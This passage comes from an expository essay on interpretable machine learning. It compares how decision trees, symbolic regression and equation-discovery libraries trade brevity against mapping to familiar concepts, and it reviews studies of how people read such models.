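Adding a few fractions to the library isn't a general solution, because each would need the right number in place of 0.02 before the regression began. *Inferring biological networks by sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics* (2016) gets round this by multiplying both sides of the equation by the denominator. After rearranging, the rabbit equation becomes

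dx/dt = 2.5x + 0.05x² − 0.1xy − 0.02x(dx/dt).

Every unknown number now multiplies a term that the program can calculate from the data, although this kind of equation needs a different regression method. The rearranged equation is also harder to interpret, because neither the rabbit population multiplied by its own growth rate nor the positive x² term represents a process in ecology. The reader has to undo the algebra to recover the predation term.

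A process library avoids this extra work because it can store the whole fraction under one name, but fitting the number inside the fraction is slow. Langley and Arvay report that switching to linear regression made process modelling 83,000 times faster. However, their newer program can't handle rates with unknown parameters, so it can't learn this form of predation either.

### Short equations that mean nothing to the reader

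Many researchers call any short equation interpretable. Rowan and Doostan reviewed 16 works on equation discovery and symbolic regression and distinguished three meanings of the word. Sparsity means that the model is a compact expression made of familiar functions. Transparency means that someone can look at the expression and easily infer how it behaves over a wide range of inputs. Mechanism means that someone understands the expression's physical meaning. All 16 works equated interpretability with sparsity, eight also with transparency and only two also with mechanism. One of those two used a library in which every term had a known physical meaning.

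These counts involve some guesswork, since most of the works never define interpretability. Rowan and Doostan acknowledge that the original SINDy paper doesn't explicitly discuss it, and they infer the paper's position partly from its comparison with Kepler. They also list Cranmer under sparsity alone, although he holds that the simplest formula is the one its user finds easiest to interpret. The survey is better evidence of a habit in the field than of a carefully considered position.

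Their first argument against the habit is a thought experiment about a beam fixed at one end. An engineer pushes on the free end with force F, measures how far it moves, u, and obtains

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive numbers. She recognises the first term as the ordinary elastic response and the second as a stiffening of the beam at large deflections. She can also see that u starts to fall once F exceeds λ₁/2λ₂, and since pushing harder should not bend a beam less, she won't trust the equation beyond that point. She might even object to the second term altogether. An equal push in the opposite direction should bend a symmetrical beam equally far, but F² has the same sign either way.

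Now let F be the hours a student spends preparing for a test and u her score relative to the average. The equation is as short as before, but Rowan and Doostan ask whether anyone can still say what its two terms represent or where it stops making sense. A teacher might reasonably guess that the first term represents learning and the second exhaustion, but she has no theory of learning that requires a squared term. She also has no equivalent of the engineer's reason for distrusting the equation at high values, and too much study may really lower scores.

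The second example concerns the concentration c of some substance, such as a dye in a river, at position x and time t. A sparse regression returns

∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c = 0.

A specialist can name every term in this equation except the last. The familiar terms are the change over time, advection (the current carries the dye along), diffusion (the dye spreads out) and a chemical reaction that produces more dye. The last term removes dye fastest where the concentration is high and changes steeply from place to place, but no known process does this. Rowan and Doostan consider the objection that such a term must be unphysical, and reply that a scientist who dismisses every term she doesn't recognise can't discover anything new.

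Their third example is long but, in their view, interpretable. It gives the energy stored in a rubber-like material when someone deforms it:

0.398J + 3.095 log[(1 + e^(−1.356I₂))^1.314 · (e^(0.755I₁) + 1)^0.515 · (e^(0.135I₁ − 0.319I₂ − 0.329J) + 1)^1.874 + 1] − 6.686.

J measures the change in volume, and I₁ and I₂ are standard measures of how far the material has stretched. Earlier researchers obtained the expression by removing most of the connections from a neural network. Rowan and Doostan accept that nobody can tell by looking at it how the energy responds to a small stretch. But a specialist knows that the whole expression represents the material's stored energy and can use it to derive the forces in the material. Rowan and Doostan add that this would still be true if the expression were a full-size neural network.

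The beam and dye examples show convincingly that a short equation may mean nothing to its reader. The third example, the energy function, is less convincing because Rowan and Doostan accept a meaning for the whole function, whereas they ask for the meaning of each term in the dye equation. If a meaning for the whole is enough, a secret neural network that estimates the risk of re-arrest also has a clear meaning, because people know what a risk of re-arrest is. But the defendant wants to know how the parts produce the estimate, and an engineer may want to know the same about the energy.

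### A definition based on physical principles

Rowan and Doostan define a learned model in the physical sciences as interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a model they can derive that way. Advection meets the first condition because it follows from the conservation of mass. The energy function meets the second because measurements determine its form, but it has a fixed place in a theory based on the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Which principles count as basic depends on the field, so an engineer may start from laws of thermodynamics that a statistical physicist would derive from more basic principles.

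The definition does not include length. It also implies that the basic principles themselves are not interpretable, which raises a problem for discoveries that are really new.

It works surprisingly well in ecology. Any change in the number of rabbits in a closed territory must equal births minus deaths, which is a conservation law of a sort. The formula for predation that levels off can also be derived. Suppose a fox that did nothing but search would find 0.1x hundred rabbits a year, and that catching and eating a hundred takes 0.2 years. If it eats n hundred rabbits in a year, it has only 1 − 0.2n of the year left for searching, so

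n = 0.1x(1 − 0.2n), which gives n = 0.1x/(1 + 0.02x).

This is the fraction in the rabbit equation. Readers who have seen the derivation know why the fraction has that form and what the 0.02 stands for, but others may find it as opaque as any formula from symbolic regression. Rowan and Doostan partly address this problem by assuming a reader with training in the relevant field.

The definition works poorly further from physics. CORELS's list of three rules for predicting re-arrest follows from no basic principle and belongs to no theory that does, so it would fail the definition, while the energy function would meet it even as an enormous neural network. Most people would probably rank the rule list higher, since a defendant can check each rule against his own record. Rowan and Doostan intend the definition only for science, and they leave questions of trust and discrimination to those who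 apply it. The rule list is therefore not a counterexample, but their definition can't replace a general account of what makes a model readable.

They do find a use for short equations that nobody can interpret yet. Scientists who have never heard of advection or diffusion might have two models of the dye, a neural network and a short equation with one term for each of these processes. Neither would be interpretable to them. But someone may later derive the short equation from the conservation of mass, which would give its terms a meaning, whereas there is little hope of deriving the weights of a neural network. Similarly, people used the ideal gas law, which BACON rediscovered, for decades before they could explain it by the motion of molecules.

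Rowan and Doostan doubt that this benefit extends to empirical parts like the energy function, since nobody expects to derive those. The benefit also depends on the short equation being right. The terms −1.16y − 0.023xy are short, but no account of how foxes hunt will lead to them, because they are a straight line that SINDy fitted to a curve its library could not express. The first term implies that each fox kills 116 rabbits regardless of how many there are, but a biologist could not explain that number by studying foxes, because it results from the gap in the library.

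## Why brevity and direct mapping pull apart

SINDy used two terms to approximate one fraction because its library had no fractions. Every language for writing models has gaps like this. A modeler can often approximate the missing function with a longer expression. Adding a new building block keeps the expression short, but the reader then has to learn what the block means.

### Range and size

Many researchers see the choice of model class as a trade-off between expressiveness and interpretability. Bahmani, Suh and Sun (2023), in *Discovering interpretable elastoplasticity models via the neural polynomial method enabled symbolic regressions*, draw it as a curve with linear regression at the interpretable end and deep neural networks at the expressive end. A narrow range of functions can be a problem. For example, they point out that some materials deform permanently at a different load when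 under pressure, and that no combination of formulas that ignore pressure can capture this well.

The main limit on trees and formulas is their size, not the range of functions they can represent. A large enough tree can represent any function of yes/no inputs, as *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) notes, and can approximate any continuous curve over a limited interval as closely as one likes. Even a standard neural network is technically a formula, as Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024) observe in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*. It therefore matters more which functions trees and formulas can each express briefly than which they can express at all.

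No language can describe every function briefly. Ten yes/no inputs have 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible yes/no functions of them. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so in any language, fewer than one function in 16 million has such a description. Because a full list of a function's outputs takes only 1,024 bits, almost no function has a description much shorter than its list. Short models are possible only because the functions people care about are unusual. A language suits a problem if it can briefly describe the functions that matter there.

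### Parity

Suppose a lamp on a staircase has n switches, and flipping any of them turns the lamp on or off. If the lamp is off when every switch is down, it is on exactly when an odd number of switches are up. This function is called parity. The drug that helped only men under 50 and women over 50 was an example with n = 2.

A decision tree for the lamp has to check every switch on every path, because flipping an unchecked switch would change the answer. With n switches, each path has n checks and the tree has 2ⁿ leaves, which is 1,024 for ten switches and over a million for twenty.

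A formula can use the exclusive-or operator, ⊕, which gives "true" when exactly one of its two sides is true. Parity is then x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ. This formula has n inputs and n − 1 operators, so for twenty switches it has 39 symbols.

The formula is short because the language contains the right operator. *Simplifier* (2025) gives the size of parity in other notations. A list of "or" clauses joined by "and" needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses, or 524,288 for twenty switches. A circuit, which can reuse intermediate results, needs only 19 operations if every two-input operator is available, and 57 if only "or" and "not" are.

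Trees can also be short if each question can be about the parity of any group of inputs. *On the communication complexity of XOR functions* (2009) describes such trees, and one question is enough for the lamp. However, twenty inputs form over a million groups, and hardly any of them will mean anything to the reader. "Is an odd number of switches up?" is a sensible question. A bank could ask whether an applicant has an odd number of three things (a steady income, a home and a guarantor), and everyone would understand the words, but no loan officer thinks in that category.

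### One rule in several languages

A more familiar example is the usual medical rule for obesity in adults, which applies if a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres is at least 30. Suppose a program has to express this rule for people between 1.5 and 2.0 metres tall. As a formula, it needs a single comparison:

weight / height² ≥ 30.

A tree that can only compare weight or height with a cut-off has to approximate this boundary with steps. It finds the person's height band and then applies the weight limit for that band. The true limit rises by 52.5 kg, from 67.5 kg at 1.5 metres to 120 kg at 2.0 metres. If the tree may be wrong by at most 1 kg, each of its weight limits can cover 2 kg of that rise, so it needs 27 of them. It also needs 26 height cut-offs to separate the 27 bands, which makes at least 53 comparisons. Reducing the allowed error to 0.5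 kg raises this minimum to 105.

A single prediction is still easy to follow. In a well-balanced tree, it takes at most five comparisons to find the height band and one more to check the weight. For example, someone between 1.746 and 1.765 metres tall counts as obese at 92.5 kg or more. Everyone knows what height and weight are, so the tree maps directly to human concepts. But a reader would have to study many of its 54 leaves to notice that the limit rises with the square of the height. The formula makes this obvious, although height squared is not an everyday concept.

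There is also a short version that hardly anyone would find meaningful. Some trees, called oblique trees, can compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a cut-off. One such question is enough here:

weight ≥ 105 × height − 91.

Between 1.5 and 2.0 metres, this straight line stays within 1 kg of the true limit. But a doctor could not explain the 105 or the 91, because both come from fitting a line to a curve. The rule would also classify everyone shorter than 87 cm as obese, because its limit is negative at those heights.

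Finally, someone can calculate weight / height² in advance and name it "body-mass index". The tree then needs only one question, "is the body-mass index at least 30?", to give exactly the right answer.

| Form of the rule | Size | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Tree on height and weight | at least 53 questions | height and weight |
| Oblique tree | 1 question | what "105 × height − 91" stands for |
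| Formula | 1 comparison | division and squaring |
| Tree on body-mass index | 1 question | body-mass index |

The last tree is short because the division and the square are now part of the definition of its input, body-mass index. Introducing a new concept makes the tree more compact, but the reader has to learn the concept to understand it. A doctor already knows body-mass index, so the tree is both brief and meaningful to her. Someone who has never heard of it has to learn the formula first, so the shorter tree saves her no effort.

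A concept is more worth learning if it is useful more than once. If a large tree needs the obesity rule in ten branches, the reader can learn one definition instead of reading ten copies of the 53 questions. Programs can invent such concepts too. One learning system introduced p1 to shorten its definition of a grandparent, and BACON treated PV as a single quantity. But a reader doesn't gain a concept just because a program invented it. If her vocabulary is fixed, a model can often become shorter only by using parts she has no word for.

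### What trees, formulas and term libraries write briefly

*Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) contrasts decision trees, which make local predictions, with formulas, which apply to all inputs. This difference explains many of the strengths and weaknesses of each.

| | Decision trees | Symbolic regression | Equation discovery |
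|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | questions that compare one input with a cut-off | inputs, constants and operators such as + and √ | terms or processes that someone listed in advance |
| Ways of combining them | each answer leads to another question or a prediction | any operator can act on any expression | mostly addition, with a coefficient for each term |
| Brief for | rules with a few cut-offs, exceptions for particular groups | smooth curves, products, ratios | sums of known effects |
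| Long or impossible for | sloping and curved boundaries, parity | lists of exceptions, irregular curves | anything that needs a term missing from the list |
| Source of the names | the inputs | the inputs and familiar operators, but not their combinations | whoever wrote the list |

A combination of named building blocks may not mean anything. *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues) says only that interpretable building blocks give their combination "a chance" of being interpretable. For example, height / weight² uses the same variables and operators as body-mass index (weight / height²), but doctors don't use it.

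### Trees that ask about formulas

Several researchers have combined these languages so that each can fill gaps in another. Fong and Motani (2024), in *Symbolic Regression Enhanced Decision Trees for Classification Tasks*, introduced SREDT, a decision tree whose questions can contain formulas. The training algorithm grows the tree greedily, as usual, but at each split it runs a genetic search over expressions made with +, −, × and ÷, and finds the best cut-off for each one. Such a tree could express the obesity rule in one question, even if no one had defined body-mass index.

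On artificial data that resemble two-input parity, an ordinary tree needed six leaves and SREDT needed two. On points arranged in two interlocking half-moons, the ordinary tree needed eleven and SREDT again needed two.

Counting leaves exaggerates the saving, because SREDT moves some of the complexity into the questions. If every question, input and operator counts as a term, the ordinary tree for the parity-like data has five terms and SREDT's has three. On diabetes data, ordinary trees had about 24 times as many leaves as SREDT but less than ten times as many terms. On the iris data, a standard set of flower measurements, they had 1.8 times as many leaves and 1.2 times as many terms.

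SREDT was more accurate than ordinary trees on five of the six main real datasets. On the diabetes data, it reached 74.0%, against 69.9% for an ordinary tree and 75.8% for a random forest. SREDT's trees were also smaller, but partly because of the set-up, which limited them to two splits in a row when there were two outcomes. The ordinary trees for diabetes were over seven times as deep. A smaller ordinary tree would have narrowed the gap in size and perhaps in accuracy too. SREDT also took 1,570 times as long to train.

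Fong and Motani call these trees highly explainable because they are small, but they didn't test this with readers. A doctor who knows what glucose and age are may still not know how to interpret a question about glucose multiplied by age. The search selects expressions that separate the outcomes well, whether or not they correspond to a human concept.

Landi, Cascione and Guidotti (2026), in *Interpretable and Accurate Hybrid Decision Trees with Selective Case-Based Splits*, build trees in which some questions are about an input and others are about how close a case is to an example from the data. They report that shallow versions of these trees perform about as well as large collections of trees. An example can be easier to picture than a formula, but the reader can't tell from it which of its features matter.

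Formulas can also include tree-like questions. *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (2025) argues that ordinary symbolic regression has trouble with medical decisions because these often mix equations with rules. Its program, Brush, therefore adds such questions to the search over formulas. Brush closely reproduced two scoring systems that doctors use.

### Equations as boundaries between classes

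Toussaint and Knobbe keep the equation and use it to answer a yes/no question. Their program, EDC, looks for a function f and predicts "yes" when f(x) ≥ 0, or when f(x) passes another cut-off chosen for accuracy. The obesity rule can be written as weight − 30 × height² ≥ 0, which needs only a linear term and a squared term. EDC's grammar allows both, so EDC can express the rule without a fraction. Each time the program adds a term, it keeps only the ten most promising equations.

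For census data on who earns over $50,000 a year, one of the equations it found was

f = 0.75 − 1.27 · own-child · education + 3.37 · capital-gain + 8.01 · exp(8.18 · married).

Every input has a name, but not every term does. "Own-child" is 1 for people who live in their parents' household and 0 for everyone else, so its product with education works like an if-statement, as Toussaint and Knobbe point out. It lowers the score only for people in that group, and lowers it more if they have more education. "Married" is also either 0 or 1, so the exponential term has only two values, about 8 for unmarried people and 28,600 for married people, although it looks like some kind of growth. A tree would simply split on whether the person is married.

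Toussaint and Knobbe compared EDC with other methods on nine real datasets. The scores below are AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear method draws a straight boundary.

| Dataset | Single tree | EDC | Linear method | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.673 | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.843 |
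| Credit approval | 0.812 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.935 | 0.910 |
| Printing faults | 0.594 | 0.735 | 0.778 | 0.870 | 0.844 |
| Sonar | 0.731 | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.917 | 0.927 |
| Average of all nine | 0.777 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.899 | 0.901 |

EDC beat the single tree on every dataset, but the linear method did slightly better than EDC on average. The richer language therefore added little accuracy on these problems, and searching it was slow. EDC took about 167 minutes on the diabetes data, while the other methods took less than a second. On the sonar data, EDC was much less accurate than the forest and the network. Toussaint and Knobbe suggest that EDC's grammar lacked the right building blocks, and that its limit of six inputs per equation may sometimes be too low.

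### Formulas with plotted curves

Some relationships are easy to describe in words and difficult to write as a formula. When engineers stretch a piece of aluminium, they plot the force per unit of area against how far it has stretched. They have names for the parts of this curve, such as the elastic part, where the metal would spring back, and necking, where it thins before it breaks. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar used PySR to find a formula for one of these curves. The best one they report, with a size of 18 and an R² of 0.970, was

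168 · cos((7.23 − cos(e^(−421x))) · (x − 2.03)) − 88.1.

None of its parts corresponds to a part of the curve that engineers have named. The plot itself is much easier to read.

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's alternative, the shape arithmetic expression (SHARE), is a formula that can contain curves plotted for the reader. An additive model can only add its curves, while a SHARE can also multiply and divide them or apply another curve to the result. To keep the expression readable, each input may appear only once, no curve may act directly on another curve, and there are no separate constants. An expression with n inputs therefore has at most 4n − 2 nodes. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar found that 86 of 100 well-known physics equations can be written in a form that follows their rules for combining parts. Body-mass index can too, as weight / s(height), where the plot of s shows that height is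 squared.

They tested this on a problem from school physics. Someone adds E calories of heat to m grams of ice that starts at temperature t₀, and the model has to predict the final temperature, including after the ice has melted or boiled away. An additive model had an R² of 0.758, or 0.875 if it could also use pairs of inputs. A PySR formula with 40 nodes reached 0.867. A SHARE with only two curves reached 0.999:

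t = s₁(E/m + s₂(t₀)).

The plot of s₂ is nearly a straight line. The plot of s₁ rises, stays flat at 0 °C while the ice melts, rises again, stays flat at 100 °C while the water boils, and then rises once more. The reader can measure physical constants from the widths of the flat parts. The first gives 78.9 calories to melt a gram of ice (the correct value is 79.7), and the second gives 540.9 calories to boil a gram of water (the correct value is 540.0).

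This example strongly favours SHAREs because the data come from a known law with sharp bends that neither of the other languages can write briefly. Under the limit of 4n − 2 nodes, a whole curve also counts as one node, although each curve is a small neural network with about 470 adjustable numbers. The reader can look at a plot instead of those numbers, so the plot works as a new building block, like body-mass index, but it is a good one only if she recognises the shape. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar accept that some curves may be difficult to interpret, and that their program is slow and mainly illustrative.

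### The separate question of accuracy

All four versions of the obesity rule make nearly the same predictions, but some are much easier to read than others. Brevity and direct mapping can therefore conflict even between models with nearly the same accuracy. Whether interpretable models have to be less accurate than black boxes is a different question.

Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped create CART and invented the random forest, thought that simplicity and accuracy usually conflict. In a 2001 paper, he called this conflict the Occam dilemma and gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was grading CART and not trees in general. CART is greedy, and computers in 1984 could not search for the best small tree. She also thinks his idea of simple models was too narrow because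 it left out additive models, which fit on a page and can predict much better than linear ones.

Her main argument uses another of Breiman's ideas, the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often predict about equally well. Suppose a complicated model and all the models close to it predict well. If simple models can approximate complicated ones, at least one of these good models is probably simple. This becomes more likely as the number of equally good models grows. Noise makes them numerous because, when outcomes are partly random, small differences between models hardly affect how often they are right.

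Suppose, for example, that a disease becomes more common above the obesity limit, but so irregularly that an error of 5 kg in the limit makes no noticeable difference to predictions. A tree on height and weight then needs only 11 questions instead of 53. Trees are still no better at representing curves, but the noise makes a rougher approximation good enough.

As Rudin says, this argument requires simple models that come close to the complicated one, and parity has none. If the switches are set at random, a tree in which every path omits at least one switch is right only half the time. Noise doesn't make the smaller tree nearly as accurate as the full one. If a fifth of the recorded outcomes are wrong, the full tree is still right 80% of the time and the smaller one 50%. Real data probably don't often behave like this, but the amount of noise alone isn't enough to tell whether they do.

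Rudin accepts that the argument is weak where outcomes are not noisy. She thinks this is why neural networks do so well on images, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. EDC's results fit this distinction only partly. The sonar data are signal readings, so it is not surprising that the forest and the network did much better. But the data on printing faults are ordinary factory records, and the forest led by a wide margin there too. Since Toussaint and Knobbe did not test an optimal tree or an additive model, a more accurate readable model may exist.

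Other comparisons are more favourable to readable models. Wilstrup and Kasak (2021), in *Symbolic regression outperforms other models for small data sets*, trained five kinds of model on samples of 250 cases and tested them on the remaining data. Symbolic regression was the most accurate in 132 of 240 tests, random forests in 37 and a small decision tree in 3. Both researchers work for the company that makes QLattice, the program they used. They took every sufficiently large regression dataset from one public collection. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, report that many datasets in that collection are synthetic and some come from exact equations. Such data could give symbolic regression an advantage.

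Billa and colleagues compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 non-synthetic datasets. Symbolic regression and a type of additive model did best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently ahead at predicting yes/no answers. These results suggest that no single kind of interpretable model is best for every problem. Methods that search for especially small models also took much longer to train. The study did not include black boxes, so it doesn't show how much accuracy people give up by avoiding them.

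Rudin adds that a readable model can improve accuracy by helping people correct their data. Her team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes from records dating back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes/no outcomes. But the power engineers could understand the linear model, and their comments helped the team find problems in the data and define the task better. Comparisons on fixed datasets don't measure this benefit.

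### Choosing among equally accurate models

If many models are equally accurate, the user can choose one that uses concepts she already knows. Rudin reports that programs can now list every good sparse decision tree for a given dataset. A hospital could search such a list for a tree that uses body-mass index and blood pressure instead of an obscure laboratory measurement. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that listing every good model is not feasible in general, so researchers usually work with a sample.

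Having many equally good models also makes it risky to treat the chosen one as a description of the world. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary model among them, and that another training run could produce an equally good model that works differently inside. If the hospital picks the tree with body-mass index because its doctors know the term, they can follow how the tree makes its predictions, but they can't conclude that body-mass index matters more for the disease than the measurement they left out.

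## What studies with readers found about size and names

Several experiments have tested how readable models are to people, but they have not all measured the same thing. An experiment might give a doctor a decision tree that predicts which patients will return to hospital, then ask her what the tree predicts for a certain patient, whether she finds it convincing, or what she would do for the patient with its help. A model that does well on one of these measures may do poorly on the others. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, give the example of a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered days. Anyone can work out its predictions, but hardly anyone would believe them or use them to decide whether to take a coat.

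### Size, form and predicting the output

In 2011 Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared four ways of writing a model that sorts cases into categories: decision tables, decision trees, if-then rules, and oblique rules, which compare a weighted sum of inputs with a cut-off. A decision table is a grid that shows the outcome for each combination of conditions. Participants used these models to answer questions, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. Participants were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, and also found them the easiest to use. A table can take up more space than a tree for the same function, so brevity alone does not explain the result.

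Participants tended to answer more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when the models were larger, although this pattern was weaker in parts of the study. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that Huysmans and colleagues did not report whether participants knew anything about the subjects of the models. Unfamiliar content may therefore have caused some of the difficulty.

Piltaver and colleagues (2016) studied decision trees in more detail, with 98 questions and 69 respondents. They varied the number of leaves, the depth of the tree and the number of branches at each split, and set tasks such as classifying a case or explaining a prediction. How far down the tree a reader had to go to answer the question mattered most. This supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a whole model and the work needed to make one prediction. A reader may be able to use a large tree quickly for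 one patient, but may have to follow every branch to answer a question about all patients.

How rules are combined also affects how easily people can use them. In a decision list, such as the three-rule CORELS model for re-arrest, a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did, whereas people can read each rule in a decision set independently. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) found that people answered questions about a model's predictions faster and more accurately with a decision set than with a decision list. When they had to describe a category in their own words, people with a decision set were three times as accurate, and their descriptions were shorter.

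Decision lists were probably harder for readers than decision sets because each rule in a list depends on the rules before it. The fifth rule, for example, applies only if none of the first four did. Leaving these conditions out makes the list shorter, but readers have to supply them. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced decision sets themselves, so an independent repeat of the experiment would be useful.

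### Longer rules can be more convincing

A person can apply a rule perfectly without believing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues measured belief by showing people two rules with the same prediction and asking which was more plausible. In one pair, about edible mushrooms, the longer rule required a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, exactly one ring and brown spores, while the shorter one required only a smell of anise.

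In five experiments, 390 people recruited online in the United States, Britain and Canada made 2,958 judgments. The researchers chose topics that people could understand without training but probably couldn't judge from expert knowledge. The two rules in a pair usually covered a similar number of cases and were about equally accurate. Participants did not see these figures in the main experiment on length.

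Participants could express a strong or weak preference for either rule, or no preference. The table shows the correlation between length and plausibility, measured by Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if there is no relationship. The last column comes from a later experiment, for which the researchers reported τ for only two of the four subjects.

| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | τ for length | τ after a test on "and" |
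|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People did not prefer shorter rules on any topic, and they preferred longer ones for cities and mushrooms. The mushroom evidence is limited because all 250 judgments concern the same ten pairs. The analysis also treats every judgment as independent, even though many came from the same person, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

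People may prefer longer rules because they misunderstand "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues", for example, includes people who are only one of the two. A reader who interprets a rule's conditions this way will think that each extra condition makes the rule apply to more cases, when it makes the rule apply to fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an entry test that required people to notice that nothing could satisfy a rule with contradictory conditions. The preference for longer rules then disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms.

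The new test also changed who took part. With it, the share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. So the preference may have disappeared for cities because the remaining participants were more careful in general, rather than because they understood "and" better.

Another explanation is that a longer rule gives a fuller picture of the category. For example, "has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but adding its size, grey skin, tusks and large ears gives the reader a much better idea of what elephants are like. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that fuller rules are often more useful to people, even though they take longer to read.

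Readers may also want a model to reflect what they already know. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) in which 100 students compared the comprehensibility of trees and rule sets. The students preferred larger models for data on labour agreements and smaller ones for data on contact lenses, which they were expected to know less about. With only two datasets, some other difference between them could explain this. But Kononenko had found something similar in 1993. Medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred a model that showed the weight of every attribute, sorted into evidence for and against the diagnosis.

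These preferences don't show that people understand longer models better. Izza and colleagues found that many paths in decision trees contain conditions that don't affect the prediction. If readers find longer rules more convincing, such conditions could make an explanation more persuasive without making it more informative.

### Familiar names and new terms

Donald Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires a learned model to improve a person's performance. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues turned this into a test similar to a reading comprehension exercise. Participants study a logic program, a set of rules about how things are related, and then answer questions about it. The proportion of correct answers measures how comprehensible the program is for that group.

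Their first experiment used four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The researchers always called the relation p, so participants had to work out what it meant. Some saw rules about "father" and "mother" with a family tree of ordinary first names. Others saw q1 and q2 instead of "father" and "mother", and two-letter codes instead of first names. For two of the four relations, each participant saw a version with an extra relation, p1, which meant "parent".

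The study analysed answers from 78 cognitive science students in Osnabrück who had taken a course in logic programming. They answered seven questions about each relation and tried to name it. Familiar names made the programs easier to understand. Students who found the right name for a relation also answered significantly more questions correctly. Only 32 of the 78 students recognised the ancestor relation, whose definition refers to itself.

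It's not clear whether finding the name helped students answer the questions or understanding the rules helped them find the name. In an earlier trial with 16 computer science students, some wrote down names for the relations before answering, apparently because it made the questions easier. But in the main experiment, asking participants to think of a name first did not improve their answers.

The extra relation p1 reduces the definition of a great-grandparent to three rules from eight, one for each combination of father and mother over three generations. Yet the shorter version helped readers only in the hardest condition, where the other names were also unfamiliar and the naming question came last. Scores there rose by about 1.6 questions out of seven, which could have been chance (p = 0.09).

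So making the program much shorter had little effect when the short version relied on a term that readers had to decode. The experiment doesn't show how much a familiar term would have helped, because no one saw the short program with "parent" in place of p1. That version would have been short, with a familiar name for every part except the relation that participants had to identify.

Lage and colleagues (2019) compared more directly how new terms and extra length affect readers. They gave people decision sets about the food preferences and medical treatment of fictional aliens, so that prior knowledge would not help. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined terms and how often the same variables appeared. Participants had to predict an output, check a proposed one or say whether a change to the input would alter it. New terms slowed them down more than extra length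 did.

This fits the example of body-mass index, which shortens the obesity rule but saves no effort for someone who has to learn the definition first. Because the experiment used aliens, nobody had used the terms before, so prior familiarity could not affect the result. That also limits how far the result applies, since a doctor may have used body-mass index for twenty years. Learning a term might also be worth the effort in a model that someone uses every day, which a short experiment cannot test.

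### Better decisions and unnoticed mistakes

In their second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether a learned program helps people more than the data alone. They disguised the grandparent relation as a fictional chemistry problem and asked participants to work out which pairs of substances react to produce heat. One group of 22 students first saw only examples, four positive and four negative. Thirteen of them tried to write down the rules, and only one succeeded.

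Without that student, the group answered an average of 1.8 of the seven questions correctly. After they saw the rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples, their average rose to 5.2. Another 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.3, which was not significantly different.

The rules helped the students, who didn't need familiar names to use them. But the chemistry was fictional and the rules were correct by design, so anyone who applied them properly got the right answer. Real models are sometimes wrong, so a doctor also needs to know when to ignore one.

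Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and participants either saw its weights or saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same in every version, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

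People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when this would have improved their estimates. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as a price that was far too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suggest that the weights gave people too much information to take in, so they paid less attention to the apartment.

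This is important evidence against the assumption that people will find a model's mistakes if they can read it. Even with the tanh formula for the planets, readers will notice the flaw only if they think to check what happens at large distances. The participants who estimated apartment prices had less reason to examine the model and little training in how to do so. An expert with time to study a model before using it might well do better, but a separate study would have to test this.

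People could predict the output of a small transparent model, but using it didn't help them make better decisions. A test of prediction therefore can't replace a test of decisions, and researchers who recommend short models because people can simulate them still have to show that this leads to better choices.

### Which formulas people can follow

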